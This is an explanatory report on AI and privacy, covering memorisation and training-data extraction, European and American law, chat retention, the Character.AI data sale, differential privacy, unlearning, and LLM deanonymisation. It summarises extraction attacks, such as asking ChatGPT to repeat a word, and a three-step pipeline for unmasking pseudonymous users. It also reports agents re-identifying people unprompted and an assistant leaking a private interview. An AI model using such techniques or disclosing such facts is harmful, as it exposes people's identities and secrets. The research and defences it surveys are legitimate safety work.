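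The reply works less well for a newspaper column or a company's website, which are written to reach as many readers as possible. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, concluded that developers should train only on text that people produced explicitly for public use. That is a sensible line, though it is hard for a crawler to identify such text. And the person who published a fact is often not the person it is about. If the woman's sister blogged about the illness, the woman herself never invited anyone to read about it, so the argument from publication doesn't apply to her.

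So the fact that a page is public is a fairly good reason to let a company learn general patterns from it, but a poor reason to let the company keep and repeat particular facts about people. It therefore matters a good deal how much a model keeps of the text it was trained on.

### What a model keeps

A language model memorises training text when it retains the text in a form that someone can reproduce. Training adjusts the model to better predict the next word of its training text. For most sentences, the model can improve its predictions by learning grammar and common facts, but no general rule predicts a telephone number. If the same number appears repeatedly in the training text, the model can reduce its error on that number only by learning the digits.

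Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, showed that outsiders could extract training text from a language model. They generated 600,000 passages with GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages. They picked out 1,800 that looked memorised, for example because GPT-2 gave them a much higher probability than a smaller model did, and checked these against the training data. A third of them, 604, were memorised. Of those, 46 named individuals outside news stories and 32 gave contact details. Some of the memorised text appeared in only one training document. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that a model produced a passage that appeared ten times in its training data about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once.

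GPT-2 continued whatever text it received. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further to behave as an assistant, and it looked safer because it almost never recited its training text in ordinary use. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. After many repetitions it began to output training text, which the further training had hidden but not removed. For about $200 in fees, the researchers collected more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages, and 16.9% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details.

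Companies have since blocked that trick, but the general finding has held up on later commercial models. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave the opening of a book to four models sold in 2025 and kept prompting them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter novel without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced as much as 95.8% of a book, but only after such an attempt. GPT-4.1 stopped after 4%.

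Those figures are better evidence about safeguards than about the risk to an ordinary person, because many copies of Harry Potter are online and the forum post appeared only once. Models also can't store all of their training text. *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that a model can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter, which is one of the adjustable numbers that make up the model. If that figure, which comes from small models, holds for larger ones, a model with 100 billion parameters could retain about 45 gigabytes, while its training text might fill 60,000 gigabytes. Most posts therefore leave nothing that anyone could extract word for word. But nobody can tell the woman in advance whether hers is an exception, and people whose details appear on many pages run a higher risk.

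### Europe's three-part test

The GDPR applies to personal data even when they are already public, so a company that scrapes European web pages needs one of the regulation's legal grounds. Because getting consent from a billion people is impractical, companies rely on the ground of legitimate interests, which requires them to pass a three-part test.

1. **Interest.** The company must have a lawful, real and clearly stated interest. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2024, in a case about a Dutch tennis federation that had sold members' details to sponsors, that a commercial interest can qualify.
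2. **Necessity.** The company must be unable to achieve its aim as well by less intrusive means, which brings in data minimisation. If it could remove names and addresses and still build the chatbot, it has no case for keeping them.
3. **Balance.** The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. What they could reasonably expect counts for a lot here.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied this test to AI in Opinion 28/2024 at the request of the Irish regulator. It accepted that developing a conversational assistant can be a legitimate interest. To weigh that interest against a person's own interests and rights, it told regulators to consider the source of the data, her relationship with the company and whether she knew that her posts were public. Companies can strengthen their case by leaving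 out sensitive sites or letting people object before training starts.

The Board also rejected the view that a finished model never contains personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance that anyone could extract training data about a person from it, or obtain them through queries, is insignificant, so extraction experiments are legal evidence. A Munich court reached a similar conclusion in a copyright case in November 2025, holding that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics they could reproduce. If a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator may order it to retrain the model or even delete it.

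European regulators and courts have opposed some uses of people's online data and allowed others. The Dutch authority fined Clearview AI 30.5 million euros in 2024 for its database of scraped faces. The same year, X agreed to stop using certain posts by Europeans to train its chatbot Grok after the Irish regulator took it to court. Meta paused its own training plans in June 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, then resumed them a year later with an objection form and a promise to use only adults' public posts. In May 2025, the Cologne Higher Regional Court refused a German consumer group's request for an injunction against Meta. The court found that Meta had a legitimate interest, that no less intrusive method would work as well, and that users' interests did not outweigh Meta's, given that the posts were public and users could object.

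The Cologne ruling is reasonable for a user who knew their post was public and received a notice, but it is a weaker precedent for scraping in general. The woman from the forum has no account with the AI company, so she will receive no notice and probably never find the form. She has a right to object, but she would have to guess which companies to write to.

### The reform in Brussels

European lawmakers are now rewriting the rule. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One new article would name legitimate interest as a ground for using personal data to develop and run AI. The member states' governments, which negotiate as the Council of the EU, at first opposed the article entirely. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that an April 2026 draft showed their opposition,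 but that the EU's data protection authorities had favoured the article if it came with safeguards. A draft of 21 May deleted the article, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

By autumn the governments had changed their minds. On 21 October the Council of the EU agreed a negotiating position, announced in its *Digital rulebook* (2026), that restored the article as Article 88bis. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that companies could train without consent but would still have to weigh their interests against people's, and that people could object whatever legal ground the companies used. Health data and other sensitive categories could remain only incidentally. A company that found them would have to delete them or, if it could not, keep them out of the model's answers. The Council also dropped the plan to make websites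 obey a choice that people set once in their browser.

The campaign group noyb, run by the lawyer Max Schrems, calls the result a "digital expropriation". noyb's *AI* argues that the text assumes the company's interest prevails, even over people who were never its customers and even for data they entered decades ago, and that the listed safeguards add nothing because they would apply anyway. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* makes the milder objection that the rule risks creating a presumption in favour of large-scale reuse. KIberblick's reading fits the wording better, since the article refers to the existing ground, which includes the balancing test. But noyb and EDRi have a point about practice. Once a statute names AI training as an example of a legitimate interest, a regulator will find it harder to rule against a company, even with the test unchanged.

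The vote is a limited guide to the governments' views on AI. noyb counts Germany among the article's supporters, but Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the whole position. KIberblick attributes Germany's criticism mainly to concerns about protecting trade secrets.

None of this is law yet, so in December 2026 companies in Europe still have to pass the old test. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations among the institutions can start only then. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found the camps in Parliament still far apart in October. Members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, which noyb's *Ranking* analyses.

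### The United States

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy statute (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*), and an American company needs no legal ground before it collects data about people. State law largely treats published information as free to use. California's privacy act does not count as personal information anything that a business reasonably believes the person made available to the general public, though it does protect what the person restricted to a particular audience. In 2022 a federal appeals court found that scraping public LinkedIn profiles probably did not break the main federal law against hacking, but the scraping company, hiQ, later lost because it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

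In that case, LinkedIn could enforce its contract, but the people in the profiles could not. Under American law, a novelist whose book a company copies can sue over copyright, and Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle such claims over pirated books. A person whose health information the company copies usually can't sue. Solove and Hartzog argue in *The Great Scrape* (2024) that scraping on this scale conflicts with nearly every principle of fair information practice. That is hard to deny, since the people whose information is scraped don't know it is happening.

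American regulators have more power over companies that deceive their own customers. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo storage app, delete the face recognition models it had built from users' pictures, because it had misled users about how it used them. That remedy depends on a broken promise, so it helps people who type into a chatbot much more than people whose posts are collected by a crawler.

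### What companies do with conversations

Conversations with chatbots are valuable for training because they show what people want and where a model fails to provide it. They also contain things that people would never post. Because users did not publish these conversations, a company needs their agreement or some other justification to train on them.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of six large American developers and found that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Developers generally do not train on business customers' chats by default. The table gives four companies' published rules for personal accounts as of the end of 2025.

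| Company | Training on chats | How long it keeps them | Who may read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes, unless the user switches it off | Until the user deletes them, then normally up to 30 days | Staff and contractors, for safety and other stated purposes |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes, if the user's setting allows it | Up to 5 years if it does, normally 30 days if it does not | Staff, mainly when systems flag a chat or the user sends feedback |
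| Google (Gemini) | Yes, unless the user turns off saved activity | 18 months by default, 72 hours with saved activity off | Human reviewers, whose selected chats Google keeps for up to 3 years |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes, with no general opt-out in the United States | No fixed limit | Human reviewers as well as software |

These rules change, so a user who checked them once may be wrong about them a year later. Anthropic did not train on consumers' chats by default until August 2025, when it asked existing users to choose. The window had a large "Accept" button and a smaller switch for allowing training, already set to "on". Meta started using conversations with its assistant to select advertisements in December 2025, though not in the European Union. Opting out stops training, but few products let users refuse human review, as Kochar and colleagues found.

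A company also cannot always keep its promise to delete data. In May 2025 a judge hearing the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have erased, including ones that users with no part in the lawsuit had deleted. The order stayed in force until September.

The rule on referring users to the police is the hardest of these to judge. OpenAI said in August 2025 that reviewers read conversations in which someone seems to be planning to hurt others, and may alert the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. At the time, it did not refer people who threatened only themselves. In June 2025 it had banned a user in British Columbia over violent conversations. Its staff had discussed telling the police but decided that the case did not meet the threshold. In February 2026 that user carried out a mass shooting in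 Tumbler Ridge, and OpenAI then lowered its threshold.

A credible plan to kill someone easily passes Moor's test for a justified breach of privacy. If a company lowers its threshold for reporting users to the police, it will report many more people who were writing fiction or venting, and the police will visit some of them. A company that reports users should say so prominently and in advance, as Moor's publicity principle requires, since people confide in a chatbot partly because they think nobody is listening.

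### The Character.AI sale

The rules in the table are all promises by a company about itself. Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, shows what happens to such promises when the company fails. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* reports that users kept up conversations for weeks or months and that the company stored every exchange. Some characters presented themselves as therapists or physicians, and children and adults told them about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The company stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

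Character.AI went bankrupt and put its platform and chat archive up for sale to pay its creditors. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The buyer would get the chats along with IP addresses, location data, and the risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. The opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, offered $10 million. It was formed the day before Character.AI selected it, and Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer confidential.

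The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected in late November, pointing out that Character.AI had promised users it would not sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the proposed terms would not require the buyer to follow the old privacy policy or honour deletion requests, and would let it resell the data. The coalition wanted the court to reject these terms or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive data from any sale.

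In 2000 the FTC sued to stop Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, from selling a customer list it had promised never to share. Since Congress changed the bankruptcy code in 2005, a bankrupt company that promised not to share personal data can sell it anyway only after an independent privacy ombudsman is appointed and the court considers the sale, including whether it would break other laws. In its filing, the coalition therefore argued that state law barred the sale, rather than relying on the promise alone.

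The objections seem to have had some effect, although a higher bid may also have helped. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026), the company reported a winning bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. It said that users' data would move with the service, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. The attorneys general had asked the court to protect chats that people wrote *as minors*, but this exception may not cover someone who confided in a "therapist" at 16 and is now 19, because that person may hold an adult account.

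Adults' archived chats pass to the buyer. A buyer that runs the same service can claim to use them for the purpose users had in mind. Training an unrelated model on them would be much harder to defend, but the new owner has to keep the old company's promise only as far as the court or state law requires. Storing less would have been safer for everyone.

### Filtering, noise and deletion

Developers can reduce what a model retains about people by cleaning the data before training, limiting what training can learn from any one person, or trying to remove information from the model afterwards.

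Cleaning the training data is the cheapest safeguard. Software can replace telephone numbers and identity numbers with placeholders. Removing duplicate passages also helps a great deal, because models are more likely to memorise repeated text. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found that models trained on deduplicated text recited training text about ten times less often, with no loss of quality. Cleaning fails with facts that have no fixed form. A filter can recognise a card number, but not that "the only midwife in our village" identifies someone. Filters on a model's output are weaker still, since they usually look for exact copies, and a user can get around them by asking for the same text in capital letters.

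Differential privacy is the one method that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Take two data sets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that one of them includes a particular person's data. A training procedure *M*, which involves some randomness, is ε-differentially private if for every such pair and every set of possible outcomes *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much difference one person's data can make. At ε = 0.1, including her data makes any outcome at most about 1.11 (e^ε) times as likely. If there was a 10% chance that a model trained without her data would lead an insurer to refuse her, including her data raises it to at most about 11%. The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1. At ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000, which guarantees almost no protection, though attacks in practice often achieve less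 than the formula allows.

To achieve this, developers cap the influence of each piece of text on each adjustment to the model, then add enough random noise to hide what remains. The noise also hides some of what they want the model to learn. Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025 with ε of at most 2, showed no detectable memorisation in Google's tests. It performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier, a loss that no company selling a leading model would readily accept.

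The guarantee also covers only the unit that the developers choose. VaultGemma protects a single stretch of about a thousand tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a fact about someone occurs in twenty stretches, the ε values add up and the guarantee weakens. Even an ε of 0.1 for each stretch becomes 2 for all twenty, a factor of 7.4. Brown and colleagues point out that a secret in language has no fixed boundaries and may be spread over messages by several people, none of whom is its subject.

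A person who withdraws consent wants her data removed even after a model has been trained on it. Retraining the model without her data does this properly. Developers can reduce the computation required by dividing the data among several smaller models and retraining only the one that had her text, but smaller models are worse. The other methods adjust the finished model until it stops producing the material. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) made a version of Meta's Llama 2 apparently forget the novels in about one hour of computing on a single processor, compared with 184,000 such hours for the original training.

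Later tests suggest that much of this forgetting is superficial. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) took models that had undergone such treatment and stored their numbers less precisely, as companies routinely do to save memory. Models whose treatment aimed to preserve their general ability retained an average of 21% of the material they were supposed to have lost before this compression, and 83% after it. A company that offers deletion by these methods may be mostly suppressing its users' information rather than erasing it.

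Even perfect deletion of the woman's forum post would leave what the model had learned about her disorder from other patients.

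## Does it invade privacy to work out what someone never disclosed?

A language model that has learned from other patients how a blood disorder affects daily life can recognise the signs in someone who has never mentioned having it. For example, she might complain online about bruises, joke about her iron tablets and say she is never free on the second Tuesday of the month. A doctor who read all three remarks might guess the diagnosis, and so might the model.

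The usual safeguards barely apply to such a guess. Nobody collected the diagnosis from her or opened her medical file, so there was no permission to check. She agreed only to publish some remarks about bruises, and nobody could have asked for her consent to disclose the diagnosis then, because it was not a piece of data until somebody worked it out. Mason warned that two harmless facts can reveal a third. He was writing about computer files, but language models can join facts scattered through ordinary prose.

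Researchers call this attribute inference. Re-identification applies the same reasoning to the question of who someone is.

### From guesses to names

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for facts such as where each person lived, what they earned and whether they had a partner. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that drivers associate mainly with Melbourne. The best model, GPT-4, guessed correctly on its first try about 85% of the time. People who had read the same comments and could use a search engine supplied the answers it was marked against, so the test showed that a model could match a careful reader at about a hundredth of the cost.

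A guess about someone's city or age does not identify them, but a few such facts together often do. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that postcode, sex and date of birth single out 87% of Americans. A few years later, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched supposedly anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. These attacks needed structured data and specialist skills. Most people who post under a pseudonym have relied, knowingly or not, on nobody spending days reading their comments to find out who they are. The US Supreme Court protected this kind of practical obscurity in the criminal records case.

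In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could identify people from their online posts. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's posts, and the researchers removed names, handles and other direct identifiers. They then gave each summary to an AI agent with web access and asked it to identify the person. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no answer for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

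The researchers also tested the agent on people who really were anonymous. Anthropic had published 125 interviews with scientists about their use of AI, with identifying details removed. Among the 33 who had discussed their past research, the agent seems to have identified nine and got two wrong, though the researchers had to judge this by hand.

An agent searching the web is hard to study, because nobody can tell how much of the work the search engine did. So the researchers also built a system that matches accounts within a fixed collection:

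1. **Extract.** A model reads a person's posts and writes a short profile of their job, interests, habits and stray personal details.
2. **Search.** Software turns each profile into a list of numbers, so that similar profiles get similar numbers, and picks out the nearest candidates.
3. **Reason.** A model compares the candidates with the target and chooses one or none. In some tests a stronger model then checks the chosen pair.

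The system also ranks its answers by confidence, so an attacker can discard the doubtful ones. The researchers reported how many people it identified when 90% or 99% of the names it gave were correct.

In the largest test, researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to their owners' accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. At 99% precision, the system found 45.1% of the matching accounts. Without the reasoning step it found 4.4%, and a version of the Netflix method found 0.1%. Cutting the pool to 1,000 accounts raised the share found at 90% precision only from about 55% to 68%, so being among many other users protects anonymity less than one might hope.

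People who say little are much harder to find. In another test, researchers treated 9,781 Reddit users' posts in the main film forum and in smaller film forums as if they came from separate accounts, then had the system match them using only the users' opinions of films. It matched 2.8% of users at 99% precision. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. In a third experiment, the researchers split Reddit users' comments into two periods a year apart and hid the matching halves among 10,000 candidates. The system linked about a third of the users at 99% precision.

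These figures probably overstate the danger to a careful person. Someone who puts a LinkedIn address on a forum profile is not trying to hide, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than a main account and a secret one would. The models may also have seen some of the forum posts in training. Lermen and colleagues concede most of this. Their best-supported claim is that models make identifying people less work, since a skilled investigator would have noticed the same clues given a few hours.

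### One right answer among 10,000

Suppose a program compares an anonymous account with 10,000 people, one of whom runs it, and wrongly declares a match for 1% of the others. It will produce about 100 wrong matches and, at best, the right one. A name picked at random from those matches has roughly a 1% chance of being right, even though the program could be described as 99% accurate.

A second check can remove the false matches, but it has to be very accurate. If it wrongly passes 1% of the 100 wrong names left by the first check, about one wrong person remains alongside the right one, and choosing between them is a coin toss. A third check of the same quality would leave only the right person about 99 times in 100. This assumes that the checks fail independently, which they rarely do, because the 100 people who passed the first check are the ones who resemble the target.

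The writer may also not be among the candidates. Lermen and colleagues count errors per search instead of per comparison, which makes this case easy to work through. Suppose that when the writer is among the candidates, a system names the right person in 45% of searches and the wrong person in 0.5%, and that when the writer is not, it names somebody in 1% of searches. If it searches for matches to 10,000 accounts and all of them have one, it gets 4,500 right and 50 wrong. If only 100 of them have one, the same system gets 45 right and about 100 wrong, so most of the people it names are not the writer.

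Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one search in 10,000 had a true match, a simpler version of their system could find 9% of those people at 90% precision. To do that, it would have to name the wrong person in no more than about one search in a million. The estimate may be right, but they tested it on only 5,000 people who had no match, too few to confirm such a low error rate. Even if it made no errors in that test, its true error rate could be one in 2,000, and at that rate nearly every name it gave would be wrong.

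A false match harms someone who did nothing. If a company uses such a tool to find out which employee criticised it anonymously, the wrong employee may lose her job, and she will struggle to prove that she did not write the criticism. Wrongly inferring that someone is ill can similarly damage their loan application.

### Replications and defences

Later work mostly supports the finding that models can re-identify people, and it adds better evidence on wrong answers. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, had a model use public facts to write fictional interviews with 822 people who had identified themselves in a Reddit question-and-answer forum, so that each speaker's identity was known for certain. They then removed direct identifiers, blocked search results from that forum, and tested 15 combinations of model and settings. The five best identified 47% to 48% of the speakers. Two of those five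 used models whose weights anyone can download and run without the maker's safeguards.

Three models identified the right person in 15% to 28% of cases without web access, using only what they had retained from training. When the right name appeared in a model's search results but the model failed to choose it, it named a specific wrong person in 81.6% of cases. For the six strongest configurations with web access, only 18% to 45% of all proposed names were right, but 89% to 97% of those marked as highly confident were. An attacker who acted on every proposed name without checking would therefore accuse more wrong people than right ones.

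These people had public profiles. When Wen and Li searched all 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had released, with ordinary workers as well as scientists, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%.

They tested defences on 143 of their fictional interviews, each already identified by at least one configuration, so the starting figure is higher than in the main test.

| Defence | Average share of speakers identified |
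|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Mask names, places and organisations | 62.0% |
| Mask them and reword the text | 45.9% |
| Remove passages that a specially trained model marked as identifying | 35.1% |
| Replace true details with plausible false ones | 34.2% |
| Instruct the attacking model not to identify anyone | 21.6% |

Masking names is the standard way to anonymise a transcript, but it does little to hide someone's identity, because a job, a project and a span of years can identify them. False details worked better, though several models flagged the contradictions as transcription errors. False details also make the text untrue, which defeats the purpose of publishing an interview.

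The instruction not to identify anyone had the largest effect, but an attacker would leave it out. In 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it in a search, and 58% of them still described the person in some detail. Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can reliably detect such attacks, because summarising posts, searching and ranking candidates all look like ordinary work.

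An instruction to protect privacy is more useful against accidental re-identification, which Ko, Jeong and colleagues found to be common in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026). They gave agents two small tables, one with names and one without, that shared exactly one person. The user asked an ordinary question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 also identified the shared person in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in at most 25%. With the privacy instruction, Claude's identification rate fell to 7%, and its task completion rate fell from 97% to 92%. But when the user named a particular person to look for, the same instruction cut Claude's completion rate from 99% to 45%.

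Hiding one's account protects privacy only partly at best. Some services pass on people's prompts to an AI company without their names or internet addresses. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, tested whether the company could recognise its former customers from what they typed. It could link at least one conversation to the right person for 50% to 75% of about 30 programmers, and for up to 10% of a larger group of general users, at a setting that also mistook one stranger in ten for a former customer. Tools that rewrite prompts in a neutral style barely helped. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that models also picked the author of an anonymised paper 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers given the same hints.

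### Does a correct guess wrong anyone?

A woman turns down wine at dinner, leaves early and asks a colleague about prams, and her friend guesses that she is pregnant. Hardly anyone would say that the friend has violated her rights. In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Mainz (2022) defends the Inference Principle, which holds that someone who obtains information legitimately may infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In his example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, not realising that this means his kidneys have failed, and Tom infers that they have.

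Mainz gives two main reasons for thinking that inferring something a person never disclosed does not violate their right to privacy. If every step in working it out was legitimate, it is hard to see where a wrong could have come in. And if the inference itself were the wrong, a mere thought would violate someone's rights. Thomson had already denied that anyone could violate a man's right to privacy "by simply knowing something about him".

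Rumbold and Wilson's *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (2018) takes the opposite view and begins with a real case. In 2014 the Samaritans, a British and Irish suicide-prevention charity, launched Radar, an app that scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress. The app did not tell people it was scanning their tweets. The charity said privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. A petition accused the charity of sharing sensitive information about people's mental health, and it withdrew the app after nine days.

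Rumbold and Wilson argue that a person gives up a right only by intending to. They imagine Annabel, an actress with a rare genetic disorder that she keeps secret. To encourage research, she posts her DNA sequence online under her own name, unaware that an expert could read the disorder from it. Brian, a researcher, identifies the disorder from the sequence and tells the newspapers. Annabel meant to publish the sequence but not the diagnosis, so on this view she kept her right over the diagnosis and Brian infringed it. The duty to respect her privacy covers only facts that others have reason to think she would want to keep private, so Brian may tell anyone the colour of her eyes.

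Rumbold and Wilson acknowledge that if a privacy right covers what people infer, it seems to cover what they think. If Annabel met Sherlock Holmes at a party and he tried to deduce her illness from her stories, the attempt alone would infringe her right. They accept this, but add that nobody has a duty to avoid a conclusion they can't help drawing, and that an infringement may be justified, for instance when a family needs to know that one of them has lost her job.

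Mainz finds it hard to believe that working out what someone never disclosed invades their privacy. He imagines Tim, who knows that owners of a certain pickup truck usually vote Republican. Tim's neighbour Jones owns one, and he keeps his politics to himself but loves talking about his truck. If Tim must not infer how Jones votes, and knows that he could not stop himself, he ought to put his fingers in his ears when Jones mentions the truck. Mainz also denies that people give up rights only on purpose. On some theories, consent depends on what a person communicates, and people can communicate more than they meant to.

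The argument about Tim defeats a duty not to know, but not a duty not to pry. The friend at dinner and the doctor drew obvious conclusions, while Holmes searched Annabel's stories for what she was hiding. If the duty is not to try to uncover what we have reason to think someone is concealing, Tim may listen to as much talk about trucks as he likes. But that duty also implies that Tim does something slightly wrong in another of Mainz's examples, where he trains a model on public data to find out how Jones votes. Mainz thinks Tim obviously does nothing wrong there. That seems less obvious if the hidden fact is an illness or a pregnancy.

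Re-identification is an easier case. Someone who writes under a pseudonym has clearly communicated that strangers may read her words but may not know who wrote them. So the theory of consent that Mainz uses against Rumbold and Wilson supports her claim to privacy.

His first argument, that legitimate steps can't add up to a wrong, is also doubtful. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) describes a cancer survivor whom national law entitles not to tell insurers about her past illness. She has talked to a chatbot about her fear that the cancer will return, and has switched on its memory. When she later asks it to help with an insurance form, its draft doesn't mention cancer, but it refers to regular hospital check-ups and a career break for health reasons. The insurer's software rates her as a higher risk. Each step was lawful and the insurer never saw the word "cancer", yet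 she lost the protection the law was meant to give her.

### Scale, purpose and reliability

Mainz applies his principle to companies as well as neighbours. Facebook might, for example, infer the politics of someone who has no account from what her friends have posted. He argues that we all make such guesses about our friends' friends, and that Facebook's greater scale and accuracy make no difference in principle. Facebook may still act wrongly in how it uses the inference, for example by manipulating voters.

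Permissible acts don't become impermissible just because there are a million of them, but scale does change what a society should allow. A friend who makes one guess gains little power over anyone, while a company that can sort a whole population by likely illness or politics has a great deal, even if it never uses it. Republican political theorists object to this kind of unchecked power. Low cost adds to it. When it took days to unmask one critic, a government had to choose its targets. Now, at four dollars each, it hardly needs to.

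Purpose explains only part of the difference. A researcher who uses tweets to study how flu spreads isn't interested in who has it, while someone looking for an ex-partner's new account wants to identify a particular person. But good intentions do not determine who receives the inferred fact or what that person will do with it. The Samaritans meant well, yet their app alerted any user who followed a distressed person, including one who wished her harm.

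The more reliable an inference is, the more it resembles looking at the information directly. The philosopher Lauritz Munch, in an argument that Mainz cites but does not answer, compares a statistical inference to an X-ray device pointed at someone's safe, and sees no good reason to treat them differently if they reveal the same thing. Most people think using the X-ray device would be wrong, and if they are right, a near-certain inference is hard to excuse. A bad inference reveals nothing, so on the access account it can't reduce anyone's privacy. A woman who loses her job over a post wrongly attributed to her still has a serious complaint, but it is about fairness and accuracy, so a rule that protected only privacy would not cover it.

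### Rules for inferences

In the best-known legal proposal, *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argued that European data protection law gave people good control over the data they hand over but little over what companies infer from it. They proposed requiring companies to justify "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation, are hard to verify, and feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to show why the data is an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and that the data and method are accurate. The person could then challenge the inference.

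For the cancer survivor, the second part of that test matters most. Her career break may well predict higher costs, but the insurer would have to explain why it should be allowed to use a prediction that stands in for a fact it is forbidden to ask about.

The EU has not enacted this right, but its Court of Justice has moved some way towards it. In 2022 the Court held that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive fact, such as a spouse's name that shows someone's sexual orientation, get the GDPR's stricter protection for sensitive data. In 2023 it held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. Under California's privacy law, inferences that a business uses to build a profile of someone are personal information, so that person can ask to see them. Mainz would object to all of this, because he concludes that privacy law should probably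 not extend to inferences from legitimately obtained information.

The EU's AI Act forbids some inferences outright. It bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data, such as their faces or voices, to deduce their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. It also bans inferring emotions from biometric data at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Both bans have applied since February 2025, and since August 2025 companies that break them have risked fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

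The AI Act's bans depend on the data used as well as the fact inferred. A company that guesses from a photograph whether someone is gay breaks the Act. If it guesses from her posts, this ban doesn't apply, and she has to rely on the GDPR's rules for sensitive data. The ban on sorting people has an exception for some police uses, and the ban on scraping doesn't cover a search for pictures of one particular person.

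These rules also offer little protection against a jealous ex-partner with an AI agent. The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, and it is doubtful whether it covers someone who identifies the person behind an anonymous account for his own use and publishes nothing. Laws against stalking or harassment may apply to what he does next.

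## Can AI assistants judge what is appropriate to share?

An AI agent working in a user's accounts seldom has to infer her secrets, because she has given it access to the messages that contain them. Least privilege can narrow that access, but most useful tasks leave an agent able to read more than it should pass on. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who has interviewed for a new job and asks an assistant to draft a request for time off. A careless assistant tells her supervisor that she needs the day for a second-round interview. The assistant was allowed to know about the interview and to write the message, and it did the task she set.

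Authorisation checks can't prevent an assistant from sharing something inappropriate if the user has allowed every step. The assistant has to judge which records to open, which facts to rely on, and which of those facts the recipient should learn.

### How researchers test discretion

To test this, researchers invent a person and fill her apps with emails, appointments and notes. They give an agent a task and a recipient. Among the facts the agent can read, they mark some as required in the message and others as forbidden. In the request for time off, the date is required and the interview is forbidden. The agent completes the task if the message includes every required fact, and it leaks if the message includes any forbidden one.

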